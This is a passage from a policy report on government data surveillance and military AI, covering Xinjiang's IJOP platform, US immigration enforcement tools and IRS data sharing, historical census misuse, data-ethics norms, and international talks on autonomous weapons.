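In Xinjiang, a region of north-western China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that combined data about residents and flagged people for investigation. Those it flagged could be detained indefinitely.

The most detailed technical evidence comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a November 2017 version of the mobile app that officials used to communicate with the platform, and hired the Berlin security company Cure53 to reverse engineer it. Someone familiar with the app recognised the reconstructed screens. The researchers had no password and didn't connect to the platform's servers, so they could see what officials had to record and investigate, but not the live data or the central system's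 calculations.

Officials entered details as small as the colour of a person's car and their height to the centimetre, all linked to a national identity number. The platform also tracked the location of phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitored everyone's use of electricity and petrol stations. Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform collected data on everyone in the region, whatever their religion.

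The app listed many lawful activities as suspicious. They included:

- using a phone registered to someone else
- using more electricity than "normal"
- leaving one's registered area without police permission
- avoiding the front door and not socialising with neighbours
- donating to a mosque
- using any of 51 network tools, among them WhatsApp and many virtual private networks.

Officers also had to investigate people whose relatives had obtained a new phone number or had links abroad. Many of these triggers are simple rules that need no advanced AI. The platform's power came from linking many records about many people, and from having enough officials to follow up the alerts.

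The consequences depended on how threatening the authorities judged a person to be, and ranged from a ban on leaving China or entering public places to house arrest, prison or a "political education" camp. The camps held up to one million people, according to credible estimates. Detainees had no right to a lawyer. A leaked Chinese government bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as part of the China Cables, gives figures for one week in June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps and criminally detained another 706.

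Officials therefore locked up about two-thirds of the people flagged that week. The bulletin doesn't show how carefully they investigated each case, but they had reasons not to dismiss an alert. The app scored them on how well they completed their tasks, and official documents said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". The false-alarm calculation also applies only if police are looking for something definite, such as a bomber. If they are looking for everyone who donates to a mosque, hardly any alerts are false by their standard, and more accurate software would only help them find more harmless people.

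### Data platforms in US immigration enforcement

US immigration agencies have a narrower aim, finding people they can deport, and courts and journalists can examine some of what they do. *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026), a critical overview from the American Civil Liberties Union, describes the first three systems below. DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, another inventory entry, describes the fourth.

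| System | What officers use it for | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Investigative Case Management | Searching linked government and commercial records to build cases | 2014 |
| ImmigrationOS | Choosing whom to arrest and following each case to deportation | Prototype due September 2025 |
| ELITE | Mapping possible targets and finding their current addresses | June 2025 |
| Mobile Fortify | Identifying people in the field from their faces or fingerprints | May 2025 |

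The first three are Palantir products. AFSC (2026), a Quaker campaign group, counts $287 million in ICE contracts with the company since 2011. In February 2026, DHS signed an agreement allowing it to buy up to $1 billion from Palantir.

Accounts of ELITE differ. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes a modest tool that uses language models to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, for officers to check before they act. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which draws on internal ICE material and sworn testimony, describes a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, and Fortune (2026) relays that these include addresses from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

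Both accounts may be accurate, because the inventory covers AI, and a map that displays database records needn't contain any. The narrower description also spares DHS the extra risk checks that apply to "high impact" AI systems. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that federal rules give a system this label if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. DHS applied the label to 35 of its 86 law enforcement uses, including Mobile Fortify but not ELITE. DHS argues that an address alone doesn't decide an arrest. But a wrong address can send armed officers to a stranger's home, and DHS hasn't published how often officers reject the software's suggestions.

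Unlike Lavender's score, ELITE's rates the address rather than the person. Its map can still bring many people who are not suspected of anything under scrutiny. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites reporting and officers' testimony that ICE uses the map to find "target rich" areas, where many people have an "immigration nexus". According to Feng and Stanley, that term covers anyone who has dealt with an immigration agency, including naturalised citizens. A block where 40 people became citizens years ago could therefore look as promising on the map as one where 40 people have deportation orders.

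404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones* reports a senior official's claim that officers can look up 20 million people on their phones. The Pew Research Center estimated that 14 million unauthorised immigrants lived in the United States in 2023. Unless that population has since grown enormously, either the list includes many people with legal status or the official exaggerated. ICE made more than 51,000 arrests in July 2026, according to Cox. Nobody has shown how many of those arrests depended on ELITE, and some may be due to ICE's rapid expansion, in which it hired over 12,000 people.

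Some new ICE recruits could use ELITE, a Palantir app, before ICE had finished checking their backgrounds. For *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, Loftus (2026) interviewed five ICE officials who said that every deportation officer's phone comes with ELITE. DHS has not published the privacy assessment that the law requires for the app. Officers also use Mobile Fortify, an app that scans people to identify them. According to a DHS document quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, people can't decline a scan, officers may scan anyone regardless of citizenship, and the government keeps the images for 15 years even if they match nobody. Tech Policy Press mentions a documented case in which Mobile Fortify misidentified someone.

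ICE may also be using these systems on people it has no power to deport. Knutson (2026), in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel's Palantir, new documents show*, cites court filings that accuse ICE of using ELITE to store photographs and licence plates of people who observed its operations. DHS has repeatedly denied keeping a database of protesters. Mother Jones (2026) reports that government lawyers acknowledged that officers had "suggested otherwise", but said those remarks contradicted department policy. Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE denies having a protester database*, reports that officials have since admitted to collecting information on some protesters. The dispute is partly about what counts as a database, but that distinction matters little to people whose photographs an officer can find by searching for their licence plates.

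The evidence on voters is more concrete. An internal report from July 2026, which a legal group obtained through a records lawsuit, describes voter data from six states as "pending Palantir entry into ELITE". The report shows officials planned to add the data, but not that officers ever used it. Knutson points out that voter rolls contain very little information about non-citizens.

### Does surveillance reduce protest?

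It is hard to measure whether AI surveillance works, because governments buy more of it where they expect trouble. The cities with the most facial recognition might also have the most protests, even if the technology prevented many others. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem in a study of China. They combined 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government procurement records, which included 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

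They first asked whether unrest leads police to buy AI. When a prefecture's unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), its AI contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimate was 0.35 to 0.38 when they counted only unrest that local weather helped to explain. Rain or thunder can determine whether people gather on a day when protests are happening elsewhere in the country, but it gives police no other obvious reason to buy software.

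The researchers then used the weather to test whether the technology works. Weather that usually favours unrest led to less of it where police had already bought more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect, which suggests that the analysis mattered more than the footage. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no clear difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect competent local government.

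This is good evidence that surveillance reduces protest, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Given the standard error, the main estimate is compatible with anything from almost no reduction to about half. Police purchases weren't random, although the weather was, and a contract doesn't show how officers used the software. Beraja and colleagues caution that China doesn't owe its political stability mainly to AI. Police forces that bought the software hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of those hires worked at desks, as one would expect if software was replacing some patrols.

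### Who buys it abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 surveillance AI export deals from 2008 to 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had 250 deals and the United States 215. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The equivalent figure for the United States was close to zero.

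Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance technology from China in years of domestic unrest. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that purchases were rising before the unrest, and no similar pattern among mature democracies. The purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of elections and other political institutions. This doesn't prove that the technology caused the decline, since a government suppressing its opposition may buy cameras and rig an election for the same reason.

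Democracies also buy a lot of this technology. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18 import deals each and the others fewer than nine, mainly because democracies tend to be richer. The data come largely from company announcements and news reports, so they miss secret sales. American firms might be especially reluctant to publicize sales to dictators, but excluding the United States made little difference to the comparison between China and other exporters. Sales data also don't show how buyers use the technology, and a "smart city" system can be used to manage traffic or to track a journalist.

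### The security case

Governments have real reasons to want these tools. DHS says Mobile Fortify helps officers in the field confirm identities when they have limited information, and that it helps protect victims as well as enforce immigration law. More accurate addresses could mean fewer raids on the wrong house. Many voters expect the government to carry out court-ordered deportations, and software that finds the right person quickly may disturb fewer neighbours than officers questioning people door to door.

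China's government presents its surveillance in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism. The threat was real. Attackers killed dozens of people at a market in Ürümqi, the regional capital, in May 2014. Chinese officials say the region has had no terrorist attack since the end of 2016. But Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the platform monitored had no clear connection to terrorism. The absence of attacks is also weak evidence that the platform prevented them, because the government locked up as many as a million people during the same period, which would probably have stopped some attackers even if it had chosen the detainees at random.

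These arguments support searches for particular suspects much better than they support scoring a whole population. A police force that wants to justify scoring could publish how many alerts its officers investigated, how many were correct, and what happened to everyone else.

### How much of this comes from rivalry?

Rivalry between states encourages surveillance partly by making governments fear foreign spies. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023, and Chen Yixin, the minister who warned about American AI models, runs the agency that hunts for spies. The Xinjiang app treated foreign links as grounds for investigation, with separate categories for people who had gone abroad "for too long" or returned from overseas. But the system covered everyone in the region, and a Uyghur student's phone call from Turkey to her parents is weak evidence of an American intelligence operation.

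The same companies often supply armies and police. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned military contractor, supplied the Xinjiang platform. ICE's case management system runs on Palantir's Gotham platform, according to heise online's *The architecture of deportation and Palantir's role in the new ICE system*. A supplier that has built software to combine battlefield data can adapt it for police at a lower cost, so military spending can make domestic surveillance cheaper even if nobody intends it to. Rivalry between states occasionally restricts these suppliers instead. The United States put CETC under export controls in August 2018 because it saw the company as a national security risk, which had little to do with Uyghurs.

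Surveillance can also help a country's AI industry. Chinese companies that won their first police contract after a period of local unrest gained access to government data, such as street video, that they could use to train their software. Beraja and colleagues found that two years later these companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, many of them for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that wants to lead in AI therefore has an economic reason to let companies learn from police data. That reason is probably weaker now than in 2020, because the most valuable models today learn mainly from text and code rather than street video.

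The timing of purchases points to domestic causes. American behaviour is the same for every Chinese prefecture, so it can't explain why one police department buys facial recognition after a protest while another, with no protest, doesn't. The study can't measure how much rivalry adds to the national total, because its method removes the effect of anything that affects all prefectures at once. It does show that local unrest drives purchases on its own, and the export data show the same for governments that buy from China.

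Rivalry explains even less of the American case. ICE expanded its systems after Donald Trump returned to office promising mass deportations, and the people it arrests are mostly workers and their families, not agents of a foreign power. Feng and Stanley say that officers are under pressure to meet deportation quotas. That pressure would give them a reason to want a map of "target rich" neighbourhoods even if China had no AI, so an arms control agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove that reason.

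## What "data for good" norms ask of a government

"Data for good" norms concern what anyone may do with data, whether or not they have a rival, so the norms are meant to cover deportations as well as wars. They began as guidance for volunteers, who had far less power to misuse data than states do.

### From volunteers to ministries

In 2009 the UN secretary-general set up Global Pulse, a unit that looked for early signs of hardship in new sources such as mobile phone records. DataKind, founded in New York in 2011, matched volunteer data scientists with charities that had data but nobody to analyse it. According to *Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018), the financial data company Bloomberg began an annual Data for Good Exchange in 2014, and a leading data-mining conference took "social good" as its theme the same year. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held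 the first AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017.

A volunteer who has doubts about a project can leave, but people can't withhold their data from a tax office without risking a fine. International bodies have therefore written rules for governments, some of them before the "data for good" movement existed. The UN's principles of official statistics date from 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. They require statistics offices to keep data on individuals "strictly confidential" and use them only for statistics.

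In UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, member states agreed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, and that any AI method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim. China also agreed, although its police had been running the Xinjiang platform for years.

The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Data Ethics in the Public Sector* address officials more directly, calling on them to be specific about why they use data, limit access and sharing, give people more control over their data, and be accountable. Like UNESCO's recommendation, they aren't binding. At a webinar in May, the OECD (2021) asked how to avoid "data ethics washing", which means adopting ethical language without changing conduct.

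This report combines these texts into five conditions that an outsider can check. No government or international body has adopted them as a set.

| Condition | What an outsider can check | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated public purpose | The agency published a specific purpose before it collected the data | The purpose is "public safety" or "efficiency" |
| No repurposing | The agency uses the data only for that purpose, unless the people concerned freely agree | A second agency gets a copy |
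| Necessity and proportion | Less data would not do the job, and the harm is not excessive for what the agency gains | The agency wants everyone's records to find a few people |
| A way to contest decisions | People learn of a decision and the reason for it, and can reach someone able to reverse it | People first hear of the data when officers arrive |
| Independent oversight | A body outside the agency can see the records and order it to stop | The agency reviews itself |

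### Maps for relief and for targeting

After a flood, phone locations can show relief agencies where people have gone and where to send water. The Jain Family Institute's *Artificial Intelligence for the Public Good* describes this use of mobility data and the use of satellite images to help predict floods and wildfires. It also warns that reusing data is often ethically risky. An army can use the same phone records to follow a suspected fighter home. Relief workers compare satellite images from before and after an earthquake to find collapsed buildings, and armies make the same comparison to see whether a strike worked.

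Taken literally, the ban on repurposing would also rule out the relief work, because phone companies collect locations to connect and bill calls. A test of necessity would separate the two uses better. A relief agency needs to know that 8,000 people moved from one district to another, but it doesn't need to follow any one phone, so the company can release the counts and withhold the individual tracks.

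This works less well for satellite images, because an image sharp enough to show a collapsed house also shows a parked lorry. Counts can also endanger a group. If they show 2,000 people sheltering in a school, one army may use that information to avoid the school and another to attack it.

### The census and the internment of Japanese Americans

American census answers became legally confidential in 1910. Within days of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau began compiling information on where people of Japanese ancestry lived. The historian Margo Anderson, quoted in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*, says the bureau's director acted on his own initiative. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reports that the bureau also helped lobby Congress for a March 1942 law that opened census data to other agencies "for use in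 connection with the conduct of war".

Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found evidence of two kinds of disclosure. The bureau gave officials block-by-block data showing where Japanese Americans lived in California and six other states. It also gave the Treasury, which ran the Secret Service, the names and locations of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area in August 1943, seven days after the Treasury requested them. Seltzer thinks this speed suggests a well-established routine. It is unclear whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the list.

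As far as anyone knows, the block data did more harm than the names, because they helped the army remove people of Japanese ancestry from their homes. The government held about 120,000 people in camps. The army might have managed without the data, since it posted public orders telling people to report. But in an apology that Snopes quotes, Kenneth Prewitt, the Census Bureau's director in 2000, accepted that its tables were "directly implicated in the denial of civil rights".

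A rule that protects only individual records would have allowed those tables. An army that is removing everyone of one ancestry doesn't need names if it knows which streets to search. The ban on repurposing therefore has to cover data about groups as well as individuals.

Fordham University notes that the bureau broke no law by disclosing the names, because Congress had already changed the law. An official who considered only whether the disclosure was legal would have approved it.

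### Fingerprints in the wrong hands

Hundreds of thousands of Rohingya fled from Myanmar's army to Bangladesh in 2017. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and Bangladesh registered them and gave them a "Smart Card". Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh gave Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could assess who was eligible to return. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) quotes a refugee who felt he couldn't refuse because he needed the card. UNHCR denied wrongdoing and said it had explained why it was collecting the data and had put no Rohingya at risk, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR shared Rohingya biometric data ‘without consent’*.

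There was a case for sharing some data, because refugees who wanted to go home needed Myanmar to accept them as former residents. But that required only the records of people who had asked to return. Consent on a form also means little if people believe they will lose aid by refusing, as Zara Rahman had warned in 2017. Refugees cannot change their fingerprints, and in *The UN’s refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman adds that biometric data are almost impossible to get rid of once shared.

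In Afghanistan, a hostile authority obtained biometric data that no one had agreed to share with it. The United States and the Afghan government it supported collected fingerprints and iris scans, partly to keep soldiers who existed only on paper off the army payroll. When the Taliban took power in August 2021, they captured some of the equipment and took over the ministries that held the records. It is unclear how much of the data they could read. Stopping payroll fraud was a specific public purpose, and biometrics were a reasonable way to do it, so the system might have met the first three conditions. But the fourth and fifth depend on courts and overseers that may not outlast the government.

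### Tax records and deportation

Americans give their addresses to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) so it can collect tax. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax information, Congress barred the IRS from sharing it with other agencies except under strict conditions. One exception covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. In April 2025 the IRS and Homeland Security signed an agreement to share data under this exception, and several IRS officials quit over it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026).

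ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. By law, a request has to include the taxpayer's name and address. But the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains that when a name and taxpayer number matched, the IRS didn't compare addresses. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a postcode, and some entries included the words "Unknown Address". The IRS gave ICE 47,289 addresses, about 90% of them without comparing addresses.

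The law also limits disclosure to officers "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation. The government told a judge that a single ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. Even at ten minutes per person, the work would take that employee about four years.

The D.C. Circuit has ruled both for and against the government over the IRS's agreement to share taxpayer information with ICE. In February 2026 it found that the IRS must disclose an address when it gets a valid request, so a challenge to the agreement itself was unlikely to succeed (D.C. Circuit, 2026). On 8 September it upheld an injunction against how the IRS had carried out the agreement, because ICE didn't have to supply a real address and the data could go to people who weren't working on the case. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without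 any individual review", as Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*.

A federal judge in Massachusetts has also forbidden ICE and its parent department to use the addresses they already have. At an October hearing on the government's appeal, the appeals judges suggested that its argument could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. They don't appear to have ruled by early December.

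The government argues that sharing data helps it find violent criminals and terrorists. A statement in Fox News' *Tom Homan draws down 700 federal agents from Minneapolis* makes this argument, but also lists removing people from voter rolls and checking which benefits they receive. Those aims may be legitimate, but the exception allows the government to use tax data "solely for" a criminal case. Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing* summarises community groups' argument that the agreement discourages immigrants from paying tax, since the IRS had assured them for decades that it wouldn't use their data for immigration enforcement.

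The law has stopped the bulk transfers for now. ICE can still ask for addresses case by case, but an officer who has to supply an address and work on each case can't request a million records. The courts acted too late to keep the 47,289 addresses inside the IRS.

### Whose good?

Ben Green objects to "data for good" because nobody has agreed what "good" means. He found that the label covered both projects to make police more accountable and projects to help police classify crimes. A centre at the University of Southern California justified one project by citing terrorist groups such as ISIS, but the project's only publication classified gang crimes in Los Angeles. It relied on police gang data, and Green calls such data notoriously biased. Many residents of the neighbourhoods concerned would have called the project harmful.

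Green thinks the vagueness is dangerous because it lets powerful people present their own political judgments as neutral facts. He was writing about data scientists, but the objection applies even more to governments, which can force people to accept their idea of what is good. China said its purpose in Xinjiang was counter-terrorism, which would nominally satisfy the first condition.

The five conditions address only part of this. They require a government to state its purpose, which opponents can then dispute, and Green wants open argument more than a single definition. But he also warns that a fair and accurate tool can make an unjust policy look legitimate. An immigration agency could meet all five conditions while carrying out a policy that many voters consider cruel, because the conditions limit how it may use data to deport people but don't determine whether it should.

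A government can also reply that defence is the highest public good, because a country that loses a war can't protect anyone's data. The fall of Kabul supports this argument. Anderson and Seltzer (2006) frame the wartime census as a similar conflict between the "common good" and the "particular good".

But even someone who puts defence first should ask whether a particular use of data helps to defend the country. Officially, the Secret Service requested the 1943 list to protect the president, because 17 months earlier a man on a train to an internment camp had told another passenger they should have the "guts" to kill the president. The man had since been in hospital with schizophrenia, and listing everyone of Japanese ancestry in Washington did nothing about him. An independent reviewer could have noticed this without doubting that the president needed protection.

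Rivalry also gives governments a reason to protect data. Aaronson (2024) notes in *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* that China, Britain and the United States see large pools of personal data as a security risk and are making them harder to access. Those measures may keep out foreign spies, but they don't restrict what a government does with its own residents' data.

### How statistics offices keep a similar promise

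Official statistics offer the best evidence that governments can follow a norm against repurposing data. A modern census office collects intimate details about nearly everyone, yet the police can't normally use a household's answers to find a suspect.

- **Law.** Congress restored the confidentiality of census data in 1947, and census law now makes it a crime for staff to disclose a person's answers.
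- **Professional independence.** Statisticians decide what to collect and publish on professional grounds, so a minister who wants a list of names has to overrule them openly.
- **Separate custody.** The office that holds the answers doesn't tax, police or deport anyone. Anderson calls this a "firewall".

Statistics offices also have a selfish reason to keep the promise, because they lose data they need if they break it. Anderson gives the example of a company that answers an economic survey and then learns that the antitrust authorities have its data. The company won't answer the next survey honestly, if it answers at all.

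The norm has faced some pressure since the Second World War. In 2002 the Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security neighbourhood data on Arab Americans. The data were already public and identified nobody, so the bureau kept its promise to individuals, but Arab Americans who knew what had happened in 1942 had reason to worry. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave agencies access to individual records from surveys of colleges. The census has not faced another emergency like 1942, so nobody knows whether its protections would hold in one.

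Other agencies can copy only part of this model. A benefits office, unlike a statistics office, has to act on individual people's answers because it must know whom to pay. It can still keep its own records and make the police give a reason for each request. The tax law works in much this way, with criminal penalties for officials who wilfully break it. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reports that the appeals court reminded the government of those penalties in September.

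### Why the norms fail

Governments can choose among competing versions of the norms, so an agency accused of breaking one set of principles can often point to another that it follows. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists more than 20 sets of data principles, for areas ranging from official statistics to genomic data. Aaronson finds that even "data governance" has no internationally accepted definition. She thinks many officials care more about competing in AI than about the slow work of agreeing on common rules.

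Breaking most of these principles also carries no penalty. Green cites a small experiment in which showing software engineers their profession's code of ethics had no effect on their behaviour. This is limited evidence about governments. But there is little reason to expect an official facing a deportation quota to pay more attention to a code than an engineer does, and the IRS stopped sharing addresses because a judge ordered it to.

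Emergency powers can remove a penalty just when people most need its protection. Congress opened census records less than four months after Pearl Harbor, and the provision didn't expire until 1947, two years after the war ended. An expiry date is still useful, because without one someone has to persuade legislators to give up a power. But it doesn't help people the government has already identified.

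A change of government can have the same effect without an emergency. After the 1940 election, the Census Bureau's director, William Lane Austin, had to retire, and his successor, J.C. Capt, supported removing the confidentiality rules, according to a press article quoted by Super Punch (2019). Capt was in charge when the bureau handed over the names. The IRS gave immigrants assurances for decades, until an administration wanted their addresses, and some officials who objected then left. Deleting records that an agency no longer needs protects people better than a law that a new government can repeal, because that government would have to collect the records again.

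## What states have promised each other about military AI

A promise to other governments should be harder to drop than a privacy law, which a new government can repeal by itself, because breaking the promise angers allies and gives rivals an excuse to do the same. But nearly everything states have promised each other about military AI is a political commitment, not law. The main attempt at a binding rule concerns autonomous weapons. Diplomats have discussed such a rule in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write a text that may or may not become law.

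### Promises without penalties

None of these commitments provides for inspections or punishes a state that breaks it.

| Commitment | What it asks armed forces to do | Major powers outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Test systems, train staff, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, and be able to switch systems off | China, Russia |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Use military AI responsibly | Russia |
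| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Keep humans responsible and involved, including in nuclear decisions | China, Russia |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans | Open only to the United States and China |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | Turn the earlier principles into testing, training and clear chains of command | United States, China, Russia |

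The US State Department launched the Political Declaration in February 2023 and published the final version that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Its measures largely matched the Pentagon's own ethical principles and its directive on autonomous weapons, so American forces had little to change. In 2025, Hegseth roughly halved the staff of the office that tests weapons independently. The declaration calls for rigorous testing, but the other endorsing states could only object to the cut, not stop it. The declaration may have been more useful to governments that had no policy on military AI and wanted one to copy.

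The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in The Hague in 2023. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's text, a general call for responsible use. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that more than 60 countries signed the text from the second summit, in Seoul, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and the United States and China were not among the signatories.

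Support may have fallen because the third text was the most practical, and procedures constrain an army more than principles do. That would fit with China signing only the vaguest of the three. The change of government in Washington may also have contributed. It directly explains only one of about 25 lost signatures, but it could explain more if other countries held back to please the Trump administration.

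Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made their statement on the decision to use nuclear weapons at a meeting in Lima in November 2024, two months after China had declined to sign a similar statement in Seoul. The United States had already made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022, so it didn't need to change its practice. The statement covers only the decision itself, not software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, although a leader with ten minutes to decide may depend heavily on such software.

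Leaders have their own reasons to keep this promise, since few would want a machine to start a nuclear war without them. But the promise does rule out handing the decision to a machine that nobody can stop, a threat that can work in a game of chicken. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to see whether the promise has been kept.

Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, wants the United States and China to go further. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports on a lecture Geiss gave in Beijing in June. He called a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now and suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He said he wished the two countries would discuss it. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, told the same audience that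 the two countries should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe.

Britain has proposed its own political commitment. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal, and it concerns AI in general. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, 50 states made a more specific call on 22 October for a strict mandate to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, and Britain didn't back them.

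### What the General Assembly has voted for

The UN General Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, each with more than 150 votes in favour. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. In these resolutions, the Assembly asked governments to share their views and attend meetings, but did not require any army to change its weapons.

The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, explain why many of them welcomed meeting there rather than in Geneva. Every UN member has a mission in New York, and the General Assembly can decide by vote. Delegates could also discuss police use of autonomous weapons and the danger that armed groups will get them, whereas the Geneva talks deal mainly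 with the law of war.

Other resolutions, covering military AI as a whole, led to a first report by the secretary-general in 2025 and informal exchanges among states in 2026. Bruun and colleagues find that much of this discussion is still about agreeing on terms and listing concerns. The discussion still matters because the Geneva talks don't cover systems such as Lavender and Maven, whose recommendations a person formally approves. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm arms research institute, warned that states may be missing a chance to connect the two discussions.

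### How the Geneva talks work

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, is a framework with five protocols on different types of weapon, including landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. A 2003 protocol requires states to clear unexploded munitions but doesn't restrict any weapon.

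A group of government experts has led the work on autonomous weapons since 2017. From 2024 to 2026, its task was to draft "elements of an instrument", meaning the parts of an agreement, without deciding whether that agreement would be binding. The group had ten days of formal meetings a year.

Most of the states involved favour a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as those whose effects users cannot limit to military targets. The second would allow the rest under conditions that might include limits on where, for how long and against what an army may use them. The approach is popular partly because it leaves open which weapons belong in which tier.

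Much of the argument has been about how to describe the weapons, because a narrow description would exempt some of them from any later rule. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most others wanted to drop it, since it might exempt a weapon that only injures people or destroys buildings. States also disagreed over whether a weapon must identify, select and engage a target by itself to be covered, or only select and engage it. India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three, so that the text wouldn't cover ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could narrow the talks too much.

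Most states accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but there is disagreement about whether the law of war requires such control. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross think it already does so implicitly. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States sees human control as useful guidance on how to comply with the law, not as a legal requirement. On the American view, an army could in principle do without it if it found another way to comply.

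### The text of September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. It describes autonomous weapons, confirms that the law of war applies to them, and calls for human judgment and control so that attacks comply with that law. It also includes measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

The description depends on what a weapon can do. According to a United Nations transcript of that day's session, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that a weapon's purpose and main function don't matter. A government therefore can't escape the description by saying it designed a drone mainly for reconnaissance. The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that people have selected and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. A missile that can attack only a particular convoy identified by staff falls outside the description, but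 a drone that can search for any lorry of a certain type falls within it.

This would settle how to classify the Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but only if an investigator could find out, possibly from a burnt chip, what its software was able to do.

The section on human control is looser. Italy's delegate said people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", which could include setting a drone's limits before launch. Turkey stated for the record that it doesn't read the text as requiring constant direct control or adding to existing law.

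The group often reached agreement by deleting text. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, records the deletion of one paragraph. According to Austria, the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other matters. Some states rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. The chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had, so he deleted the paragraph and left the subject for future negotiations. In March, Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

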